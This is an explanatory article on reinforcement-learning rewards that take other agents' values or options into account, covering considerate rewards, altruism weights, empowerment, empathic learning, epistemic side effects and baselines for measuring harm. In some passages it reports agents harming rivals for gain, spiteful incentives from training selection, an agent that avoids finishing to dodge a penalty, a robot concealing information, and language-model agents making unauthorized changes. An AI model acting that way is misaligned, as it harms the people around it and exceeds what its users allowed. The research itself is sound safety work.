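# Harm-averse rewards defined over other agents' values or empowerment

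## Rewards that take other agents into account

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its designers usually base the reward on a single task. Some researchers add a term that depends on how the agent's actions affect the people and programs around it. The term may penalize harming them, reward helping them, or reward leaving them with more options.

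A robot rewarded only for its own task can leave other agents worse off. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot cook in a shared kitchen. The cook has to take ingredients from the fridge and prepare a salad, and it loses one point for every action, so it learns to finish in as few steps as possible. Closing the fridge would take one more action and do nothing for the salad, so the cook leaves the door open. The remaining food spoils, and the next cook cannot make a meal.

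Leaving the door open is the best possible behaviour under the reward the designers wrote, so the learning has worked. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, and that an agent optimizing it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. In the kitchen, that advantage is a single step. A designer could add a penalty for open fridge doors, but the next kitchen will have a stove, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. Amodei and colleagues also observed that side effects are only a proxy for the real concern, which is damage to somebody's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues started from this observation, and their reward includes a term for how well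 the next cook can do instead of a penalty for open doors.

Current language models face similar conflicts. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave a model a batch of jobs to run on a shared computing queue, with just enough capacity to meet its deadline. A second agent then arrived that could run nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its jobs. Grok 4.3 gave up places in the queue most often, followed by GPT-5.5, then Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 17 percentage points separated the highest rate from the lowest. The experiment measured dispositions the models already had, whatever their source, and did not test a reward term. Cassel and colleagues also caution that a model may share for reasons unrelated to the other agent's welfare.

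### States, policies and values

The standard model of such a situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if everyone keeps to a given policy:

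$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{i,\,t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

Here *s* is the state at time *t*, π is the policy, and *r* with the subscript *i* is the reward of agent *i*. The subscript is needed in a Markov game, where several agents act in the same world and the next state depends on all their actions. Each agent has its own reward and therefore its own value for the same state. The fridge door barely changes the first cook's value but greatly lowers the second cook's.

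Suppose the next cook needs ten steps to make a meal, loses a point per step, and has a discount factor of 0.9. That cook's value is about −6.5 if the fridge is closed, but −10 if it is open, because the cook then loses a point per step forever. Leaving the fridge open therefore saves the first cook one point and lowers the next cook's value by about 3.5.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simplify the game in a way that much of this work relies on. Only the acting agent learns, and its reward contains a term about the others. The others follow fixed policies and start only after the acting agent has finished, so it can treat them as part of the environment. This rules out bargaining and retaliation.

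### Three kinds of harm

The open fridge is an example of harm as an unnoticed side effect. Letting the food spoil doesn't help the agent make the salad, and preventing it would take a little extra effort. In the 2021 preprint of the same paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give another example, in which an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, because walking back to the shed is a nuisance. Everyone else has to wait for the tool as a result.

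An agent can also harm others for its own gain. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples for one point each. A player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, but the agents learned to do it when apples grew back slowly or when removal lasted a long time, because the remaining player could collect all the apples. When further training changed how often they fired, they almost always fired more.

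Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs to play Gathering, with ten copies of one program in each game. When the models were given only the players' average score between drafts, they wrote elaborate combat systems. When they were also given measures of equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and showed no aggression. The scores hardly differed (4.58 against 4.59 apples per time step for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.47 against 3.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). Fighting among copies of the same program can't raise the average score much, and Gallego describes the combat as wasted actions. Some harm that appears to be done for gain may therefore not increase the reward.

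Gratuitous harm is harm to another agent that brings the acting agent nothing in its own task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example, in which an agent has to cross a small sushi restaurant to reach a goal square. One path runs through a dish on the conveyor belt and knocks it off, so a hungry customer at the end of the belt doesn't get it. Another path takes the same number of steps and leaves the dish alone.

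Gratuitous harm has two different sources. One is indifference, which would be the cause in the sushi restaurant, where both paths earn the same ordinary reward and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Krakovna and colleagues report that an agent without any penalty behaves well there, but the reward doesn't guarantee this, and an agent that broke ties differently could deprive the customer of the meal.

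The other source is a reward under which someone else's loss counts as a gain. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions, and describe how training could produce it unintentionally. If developers let several agents play and keep the one with the highest score, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same worry about selection on relative performance. An agent that learns to value rivals' losses this way might continue to do so in settings where those losses don't benefit it. This is an argument about what training could select for, and Macé and colleagues treat it as an open research question.

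Another proposed approach is to imitate people, but not everyone is a good example. In the choice experiments of *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a third of the participants put negative weight on the other person's payoff.

Even a reward meant to encourage cooperation can favour harming others in some situations. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, describe one common choice, inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent both for earning more than its peers and for earning less. The penalty for earning less shrinks whenever a richer neighbour loses something. Mohamed and colleagues note that this gives the agent a reason to punish those who take more, for instance by firing a beam at them.

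### Adding the other agent's value

The simplest remedy is to add the other agent's reward to the acting agent's own, multiplied by a weight *w*. If both agents discount the future at the same rate, adding *w* times the other's reward at every step comes to the same thing as maximizing

$$V_{\text{own}} + w \, V_{\text{other}}$$

This is symmetric altruism, in which a one-point gain for the other agent counts as much as a one-point loss, with the opposite sign. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the version for larger groups, in which *w* multiplies the average reward of all the others. The agent is selfish at *w* = 0, values others' welfare as much as its own at *w* = 1, and is adversarial when *w* is negative. If everyone has a weight of −1, the game becomes zero-sum. With two players, a weight of −1 rewards the margin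 of victory, which is why selection on relative performance leads so directly to spite.

How large *w* has to be depends on the kind of harm. In the sushi restaurant, any positive weight will do because it only has to break a tie. In the kitchen example, the agent loses one point by closing the door and saves the next cook 3.5, so the weight has to exceed about 0.29. Harm is harder to remove when the agent uses it as a means. A hit that moves ten apples from the rival to the shooter is worth 10 − 10*w* to the shooter, before subtracting what it loses by aiming, which is positive for every weight below 1.

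For comparison, the typical participant in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, excluding the antisocial minority, valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. A robot that gave others' payoffs the same relative weight, roughly 0.11, would still leave the fridge open.

A weight *w* above 1 on others' rewards can lead an agent to make sacrifices that lower the group's total. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) warns that a nearly selfless agent may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and wasteful for the group. An agent gives up *x* points to provide *y* points to someone else only if *w* times *y* exceeds *x*. If *w* is at most 1, *y* must be larger than *x*, so every sacrifice raises the total. If *w* is above 1, the agent may give up more points than it provides. The sign of the weight also matters, because someone could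 set the caring coefficient, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' version of the weight, to reduce other people's wellbeing on purpose, as they point out.

### Two design choices

Symmetric altruism settles two questions at once, and a designer can answer each of them differently.

A harm-averse reward based on another agent's value needs that agent's rewards, or a good estimate of them. Most existing methods read these rewards from the simulator, but Mohamed and colleagues object that they are rarely available outside one. People, for example, can see what others do but not how rewarding they find it. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to what it sees others do. This recovers the others' rewards only if all the agents have the same reward function. Inferring rewards from behaviour is hard in general. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that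 watching one fixed group of agents leaves each agent's own reward ambiguous, even if the observer already knows how altruistic they all are. Seeing the same agents in different groups can remove most of the ambiguity.

The alternative is to measure the other agent's options, whatever its goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward an agent for increasing the number or variety of future states that another agent can reach. They reason that having more reachable states is useful for most goals, so the first agent can help without knowing the other's goal. They acknowledge that this holds on average but is not guaranteed in a particular case.

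These rewards also differ in whether they count gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate choice in designing a penalty. One of their functions penalizes only decreases from a baseline, the situation against which the agent's effect is measured. Another penalizes change in either direction, including improvements. Their measures concern what the acting agent can still reach, but the same choice applies to terms about other agents. Symmetric altruism uses the plain difference, so losses to others lower the agent's reward and gains raise it.

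| What the term measures | Gains and losses both count | Only losses count |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent's value | Symmetric altruism; considerate rewards in their basic form | Harm-only terms, including the considerate reward that penalizes only negative change |
| The other agent's options | Empowerment maximization; maximizing another agent's choice | Protection of existing options |

Considerate rewards add a term computed from other agents' values to the acting agent's own reward. They appear in both columns because Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define several versions. The basic version rewards the agent for helping the next cook as well as for avoiding harm to them.

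A machine rewarded for maximizing a person's empowerment can still harm that person, because a large enough gain in options offsets any loss of options. Empowerment is, roughly, how much control an agent's actions give it over its later states. Suppose a person can enter ten rooms, and a robot locks one of them and opens three others. The person can now enter twelve rooms, so a robot that maximizes the number of accessible rooms scores higher, even if the locked room contains the person's medicine. Symmetric altruism has the same property for gains and losses in value. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the general point that an agent that maximizes expected utility will accept more harm in exchange for an equal increase in benefit.

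Suppose a robot locks one room and opens three others, so that a person who could enter ten rooms can now enter twelve. A term that counts only losses penalizes the robot for the locked room and gives it no credit for the other three, provided that it checks the rooms one at a time. Krakovna and colleagues' measure works this way, setting the gain in each state to zero before averaging. If the term compares only the totals, it registers no loss. Value-based terms have a similar gap, since a gain can offset a loss within the single number for a person's value. In their preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy under their loss-only reward might still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

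## Penalizing a fall in other agents' expected returns

In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method, the cook in the shared kitchen earns its ordinary reward while it works. When it finishes, it also receives a reward that depends on how well the next person can expect to do in the kitchen it leaves behind.

The designer needs some information about the next person to set this reward. The cook may not know who is coming or what they want to make, so the method uses a finite set 𝒱 of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). A value function V gives the value of every state for somebody. It can describe a particular person, one guess about what that person wants, or the combined value of a group, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number of people.

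### The formula and its three versions

Suppose the acting agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the world moves to state *s′*. A state is terminal if the agent can never leave it and earns nothing more there. The considerate reward is

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

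Here *r*₁ is the acting agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and *F* measures how good the final state is for the others. The caring coefficient α₁ weights the agent's own reward, and α₂ weights the term about others. The agent keeps its ordinary reward when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and its own task no longer counts when α₁ = 0.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define *F* in three ways:

$$\text{Expected return:}\quad \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s')$$

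$$\text{Worst case:}\quad \min_{V \in \mathcal{V}:\, P(V)>0} V(s')$$

$$\text{Harm-only:}\quad \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$$

The symbol *s*₀ stands for the initial state, before the acting agent has done anything. The harm-only version treats a person who ends up better off than in *s*₀ as if nothing had changed.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the versions differ. Two people are equally likely to use the kitchen next, and each has a value of −9 if the cook changes nothing.

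| What the cook does | The two people's values | Expected return | Worst case | Harm-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the kitchen as it was | −9 and −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Moves everything to suit one person | −4 and −12 | −8 | −12 | −10.5 |
| Tidies up for both | −7 and −7 | −7 | −7 | −9 |

Under the expected-return version, helping one person while making the other worse off can earn a higher reward than leaving the kitchen alone. The other two versions rule that out. The harm-only version is the only one that doesn't reward tidying, so a cook trained on it wouldn't tidy at all.

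The harm-only version takes the minimum for each value function before averaging, so one person's gain can't offset another's loss. This protection disappears if the designer has merged the two people into one value function.

### Four scenarios in a kitchen

The main experiment uses the expected-return version with both caring coefficients set to 1. Each agent loses a point for every action. The acting agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the return from each action in each state.

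Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare three agents. The first has only its ordinary reward. The second has a reward modelled on a 2020 method by Krakovna and others, in which an agent considers how well it could do possible future tasks itself. The third has the considerate reward, computed from the next agent's actual value function. The table lists the acting agent's extra steps, then the next agent's, compared with the number each would have needed in the untouched kitchen without considering anyone else. An infinity sign means the next agent could not finish.

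| Acting agent's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate reward | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad example, where the fridge may be left open, the two cooks have the same abilities. An agent that imagines cooking again therefore has as much reason to close the fridge as one that considers someone else.

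In Peanut, preparing the food contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most people, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The acting agent has no allergy, so when it evaluates the kitchen by whether it could do the next task itself, it stops after cleaning, and the next cook can't work.

In the salt example, the acting agent is tall and has to put the salt shaker back on a shelf. It can easily reach the top shelf, so if it plans only for its own return, it may leave the salt there, and the next cook, who is shorter, will need an extra step to get it. Either shelf takes the acting agent one step, so the considerate reward only has to break a tie.

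In Cookies, the next agent wants to bake. The acting agent has no use for the oven but turns it on before leaving, which takes one step and saves the next agent two. The harm-only version would not produce this helpful behavior.

With no discounting, the reward based on the agent's own future tasks is the special case of the considerate reward in which every value function in the set belongs to the acting agent. The Peanut and Salt results therefore depend entirely on whose abilities the value functions describe. The experimenters gave the considerate agent the correct value function, so the experiment shows that correct information about the next person produces the intended behaviour, but not how a robot would get that information.

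Language model agents still commonly damage something else while completing a task. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which covered 201 office tasks and 11 frontier models, agents made changes the user had not authorized in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. That benchmark checks for missing authorization, which is easier to detect than a loss to somebody. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring a caring coefficient. Its agents must spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals, and their briefing lists the criteria for judging the crew without mentioning the animals. The amount of extra fuel a model will spend roughly indicates how much weight it puts on the animals.

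### Different weights for different people

A single α₂ treats everyone alike. To separate them, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues number the agents and give agent *i* its own coefficient αᵢ. The term added at the terminal state becomes

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

where *V* with the indices *i* and *j* is the *j*-th guess about agent *i*'s value function, and P(*V*ᵢⱼ) is the probability that this guess is right.

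In their example, three agents want to walk to the same exit, one after another, and each loses a point per step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points when someone walks through it. Agent 1 is the learner, and it gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. If its weight on agent 2 is 0, it walks through the garden. If the weight is 1, it goes around. If the weight is 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 points, and agent 3 then has to take the long way too.

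The fence protects agent 2 from agent 3's footsteps, which is worth 20 points times the weight to agent 1. At a weight of 1 that is 20 points, far below the 50 needed to justify the fence, and at a weight of 10 it is 200. Ignoring discounting, the fence becomes worthwhile at a weight of about 2.5, or slightly more once agent 3's detour is counted. Above that point, agent 1 builds the fence for the gardener's benefit, and agent 3, who had no say in the weights, has to take the detour.

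A designer might prefer a rule to a hand-picked weight for each person. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose in their preprint to score the final state by the worst-off agent. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds two proposals. One gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, based on generalized Gini functions, a family of welfare measures. The other uses a voting method to combine the value functions within a subgroup.

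The 2024 paper restates the 2022 formulas as an approach to pluralistic alignment, the aim of fitting an AI system's behaviour to people with different values. It reuses the garden example and reports no new experiments. Alamdari and colleagues define a well-aligned agent as one that pursues its goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group, and that tries to keep others able to pursue theirs. The harm-only version would meet only part of this definition.

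### Counting what others can still do

The method can also work without anyone's value function if the designer knows what skills people have. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word option for a skill with three parts: the set of states from which an agent can start it (the initiation set), a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when it ends. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace the term about others with

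$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{I \in \mathcal{O}} P(I)\, \mathbb{1}[s' \in I]$$

where 𝒪 is a collection of initiation sets, P(*I*) is the probability that someone will next try the skill that starts from *I*, and the last factor is 1 if the final state allows it and 0 otherwise. If every skill is equally likely, the sum is simply the fraction of skills that people can still start.

In their example, the acting agent takes a key, collects a package from a locked mail room, and must leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents may want their mail later. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area, which is the furthest away. Each step subtracts a point, and α₁ is 1.

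With α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in Room 1, where 40% of the others can get it. With α₂ = 5, it walks on to Room 2, where 80% can. It goes all the way to the common area only with α₂ = 25. If discounting is negligible, increasing the share of agents who can get the key is worth α₂ times the increase. Going from 40% to 80% is worth 0.4 points when α₂ is 1, less than the penalty for a single step, but 2 points when α₂ is 5. The last 20% is worth 1 point when α₂ is 5 and 5 points when α₂ is 25. The fifth agent can enter only the common area, so it gets no mail until α₂ is high enough for this gain to outweigh the penalty for the extra steps.

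This formula treats all skills as equally important. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a variant that multiplies each skill's 0 or 1 by the skill's value in the final state. If people lose a point per step, as in nearly all of these experiments, a usable skill has a negative value and a blocked skill counts as zero, so the acting agent would score higher by locking everyone out of the mail room. Shifting the values so that they are all positive would avoid this.

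### An incentive never to finish

The considerate reward counts other people's value only when the acting agent reaches a terminal state. If that value is negative, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing.

Take the two cooks again, with a point lost per step and a discount factor of 0.9. Even with the fridge closed, the next cook's value is about −6.5. Suppose α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2. If the first cook finishes after *n* steps, its return is

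$$-10\,(1 - 0.9^n) - 13 \cdot 0.9^n = -10 - 3 \cdot 0.9^n$$

Wandering around the kitchen forever gives exactly −10, which is better for every *n*. The first cook therefore never leaves, and the next cook, who can start only once the first has finished, never gets to cook. In this example the problem appears once α₂ exceeds about 1.5, so a designer could cause it by raising the weight to make the robot more considerate.

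Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting (γ = 1), the agent's own reward is negative at every step before the end, and at least one policy eventually reaches a terminal state from any state with probability 1. Every optimal policy under the expected-return version then also reaches a terminal state with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, from some state, an optimal policy reaches the end with a probability below 1 and otherwise runs forever. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the reward for each step is at most some fixed negative number. Without discounting, the rewards over an endless run add up to minus infinity, so the policy's value from that state is also minus infinity. A policy that is sure to finish has a finite value, because its expected total reward over the steps is finite and so is the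 final term, however low. Its value is therefore higher, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy was optimal.

The same argument covers the worst-case and harm-only versions because their final terms are also finite. It also requires α₁ to be positive, since otherwise delay is not penalized. The kitchen tasks have the right kind of reward because the robot loses a point for each action. A robot that discounts the future or collects rewards along the way has no such guarantee.

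For agents that act at the same time, the preprint has another formula, which pays the acting agent a share of the others' rewards at every step:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

The sum now runs over guesses about each agent's reward function instead of its value function. If others lose points while they wait, the acting agent gets less reward for keeping them waiting. The designer has to know what other people find rewarding at each moment, which may be harder to learn than how well they usually do.

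### Where the other agents' values come from

In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer could estimate the value functions by observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing. They try none of these methods, and they warn that a wrong estimate may lead people to believe a policy protects others' wellbeing when it doesn't.

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith) describes the simulation in more detail. The robot samples reward functions from a distribution over what the human might find rewarding, uses reinforcement learning to work out how a human with each one would behave, and estimates the resulting value functions. This assumes that the robot and the human have equivalent actions available and that the robot knows what the human can observe. A tall robot that simulated a short cook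 this way would put the salt back on the top shelf, because it would assume the cook could reach it. The designer also has to supply the distribution over rewards.

Another approach is for the agent to imagine itself in the other's place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, train two networks. One learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the ordinary return the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The other learns a mixture of the agent's own value and an estimate of the other agent's. To get the estimate, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the two have swapped positions and looks up how good that state would be for the learner. The second network's training target is

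$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\, \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{\text{emp}}, a')$$

where *y* is the learner's usual target (its reward plus the discounted value of the next state), *s* with the superscript emp is the swapped state, and β is the degree of selfishness. At β = 1 the learner has its ordinary objective.

They tested this on a simulated robot sharing a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation, up to 500. When the two collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the room. The cat is the only danger, so a selfish robot gains by getting rid of it. Robots with lower β harmed the cat less often and learned more slowly, but they eventually found a way to survive without harming it.

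The method works here because a collision is bad for both agents. It would fail in the peanut scenario, where a robot without an allergy would again see nothing wrong with a merely clean kitchen. Bussmann and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, though a cat would gain nothing from doing the same. They suggest, but did not test, that an agent could project only its negative rewards onto others, since physical damage is bad for most agents while tastes and tasks differ. Their program also needs the cat's location even when the robot can't see the cat.

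*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that both agents want the same things. If the learner collects green pellets and another agent collects red ones, a network learns to recolour the scene so that the learner would do in the altered version what the other agent did in the original. The learner then applies its own value function to the altered scene. Training also penalizes changes to the scene, so walls and floors mostly stay the same, and a person can inspect the result to see what the network has treated as equivalent.

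Experiments by Senadeera and colleagues show what happens when a model of the other agent is wrong. The comparison method infers rewards directly from behaviour. In one game, the learner can open a door for the other agent but takes a small penalty for doing so. The comparison method wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked the door opening, and the learner opened it less often. In another game, the learner earns 10 points for harming the other agent. The comparison method failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent, and the learner did about as much harm as a selfish one. The recolouring method inferred rewards more accurately and the learner did less harm, though still more than when the researchers wrote the correct translation by hand.

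Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, avoid guessing what the other agent wants. Their agent generates *N* random reward functions and learns a separate estimate *Q*ᵢ for each from its own experience. Its term about others is

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, \varnothing) \Big)$$

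where the superscript others marks the state from the other agent's position and ∅ means doing nothing. An action scores well if it leaves the other agent better placed, on average, for a random goal. This makes the term closer to a measure of options than to one of that agent's actual value. A separate penalty applies to actions that leave the acting agent itself worse placed for the random goals, which discourages irreversible damage to the environment.

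The test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent has to reach a goal, vats may stand in the way, and a person may be trapped in one. An agent that steps into a vat is stuck until the episode ends, so it learns from experience that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, agents rescued the person 99.8% of the time with the term about others in their reward, and never without it.

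In a layout with an empty vat on the direct path, the term about others did not protect the vat. Agents with that term alone left 0.7% of the vats standing, compared with 99.2% once Tong and colleagues added the damage penalty. But when the vat held a person, the damage penalty alone stopped agents from freeing them. Agents with only their ordinary reward freed the person 98.7% of the time, by smashing through the vat on their way, and adding only the damage penalty cut that to 0.3%.

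### Effects on what people know

A robot can also make someone worse off by changing what they know or believe. If it moves the plates to a different cupboard, the plates are still in the kitchen, but a person who remembers the old place will look there first. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) call a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs an epistemic side effect if it is not part of the robot's stated objective. A robot can create a false belief, leave someone ignorant of something they used to know, or reveal something true that leads them to a bad decision.

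The ordinary value function can't capture this because it depends only on the state of the world, while a person acts on what they have seen. Klassen and colleagues therefore replace *V*(*s′*) with *V*(*h*, *s′*), where *h* is the history of what the person has observed. The value then depends on where the person will look for the plates as well as where the plates are. The rest of the considerate reward stays the same.

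They tested it in another simulated kitchen, with a weight of 4.01 on the human's value. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't watch the robot work. One comparison robot had only its ordinary reward, and another had a considerate reward that wrongly assumed the human could see everything. The table shows how many points the human lost because of the robot.

| Scenario | Considers what the human has seen | Ordinary reward | Assumes the human sees everything |
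|---|---|---|---|
| A: human needs the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B: human needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C: human needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | Cannot finish | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E: expired food in an open cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In the first three scenarios, the robot uses dishes and utensils from two different cupboards and doesn't know which of them the human will want. With the full method, it puts everything back where it found it, which loses it 4 points. With only its ordinary reward, it puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quicker. When it assumes the human is fully informed, it puts everything in the other cupboard, which would be closer for someone who knew to look there.

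In scenario B, this last robot does worse than the one with no concern for the human. The harm is only one point, but it comes from trying to help based on a wrong model. The robot's model is also wrong in scenario C, where it expects the human to check both cupboards. This does no damage, because the robot has put things back and the human finds the dishes on the first try.

In scenario D, the shortest route knocks over a wet-floor sign. A robot that assumes the human can see the water has no reason to protect the sign, and the human slips. With the full method, the robot goes around the sign and loses two points.

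Klassen and colleagues also give a harm-only version. Unlike the 2022 formula, it averages over the possible value functions before taking the minimum of that average and the initial one. Suppose moving the plates would give one possible person 5 points and take 5 from another who is equally likely. The 2022 formula gives an average loss of 2.5, while this version gives none. This version is easier to compute because it needs only the average, but it lets a gain to one possible person cancel a loss to another.

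Both versions penalize a false belief only if it lowers the human's expected return, and the basic version would reward the robot for a false belief that raised it. In scenario E, the robot closes a cupboard so that the human won't see the expired food and eat it. Keeping the human uninformed is safer there, but the same incentive could lead a robot to hide things people would want to know. Klassen and colleagues mention a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

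## What a loss is measured against

The harm-only reward in the shared kitchen compares the next cook's value at the end with their value at the start. This works because nothing in that kitchen changes unless the robot changes it. In most kitchens, food spoils, deliveries arrive and other people take ingredients, so the next cook's value would change even if the robot did nothing. A designer has to decide which of these changes count against the robot.

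"Lowering another agent's value" therefore has no definite meaning until the designer picks a baseline state *b* for comparison. The loss is then

$$\max\big(0,\; V(b) - V(s')\big)$$

where *V* is the other agent's value function and *s′* is the state the acting agent has brought about. The earlier harm-only formula, with its minimum of *V*(*s′*) and *V*(*s*₀), equals *V*(*s*₀) minus this loss when *b* is the initial state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the initial state one of the simplest possible choices and leave others to future work. There are four main candidates:

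- **Initial state:** the world as it was when the acting agent started.
- **Inaction throughout:** the world as it would be now if the acting agent had done nothing since it started.
- **One-step inaction:** the world as it would be now if the acting agent had done everything it did except its last action, and had done nothing instead.
- **Reference policy:** the world as it would be now if the acting agent had followed some other policy from the start, such as the routine of a careful housemate.

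### A rise to 15 and a fall to 4

Suppose the next cook would have a value of 10 if they started cooking now. On Monday a courier is about to leave groceries on the counter, which will raise that value to 15. On Tuesday no courier is coming, and fish that a housemate left out is about to spoil, which will lower the value to 4. The reference policy accepts deliveries and puts food away. The table shows the loss under each baseline.

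| What the acting agent does | Cook's value | Initial state | Inaction throughout | One-step inaction | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: sends the courier away | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monday, one step later: carries on working | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tuesday: lets the fish spoil | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the baseline is the initial state, the acting agent can take away the whole rise without a penalty, because the cook is no worse off than before. On Tuesday, it loses six points for a fall it didn't cause. Both inaction baselines instead penalize the agent for sending the courier away but not for ignoring the fish, even if it could save the fish in a single step.

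Measuring against the reference policy also gives a loss of 6 on Tuesday, but for a different reason. Suppose the fish belongs to the housemate, who is about to eat it. The cook's value still falls from 10 to 4, so the loss measured from the initial state is still 6. The loss is 0 against a reference policy that leaves people's dinners alone but puts forgotten food away, but the designer has to write that distinction into the policy.

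A penalty for a loss the agent can't prevent is harmless, since it lowers the reward of every policy equally. But a penalty causes problems when the agent can prevent the loss, for instance by taking the fish off the housemate's plate.

### Interference

Interference means blocking other people's actions or natural changes to avoid a penalty. To test for it, Krakovna and colleagues designed the sushi restaurant, where the agent can knock a customer's dish off the conveyor belt.

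Their main penalty, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become for the acting agent to reach each possible state. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from *x* to *y*, and γᵣ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty averages the decreases over all states in the set 𝒮:

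$$d_{RR}(s_t; b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b;s) - R(s_t;s),\; 0\big)$$

A room with two vases has four states, depending on which vases are intact. Without discounting, an agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both, the penalty is 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has to break one thing for its task has no reason to spare the rest.

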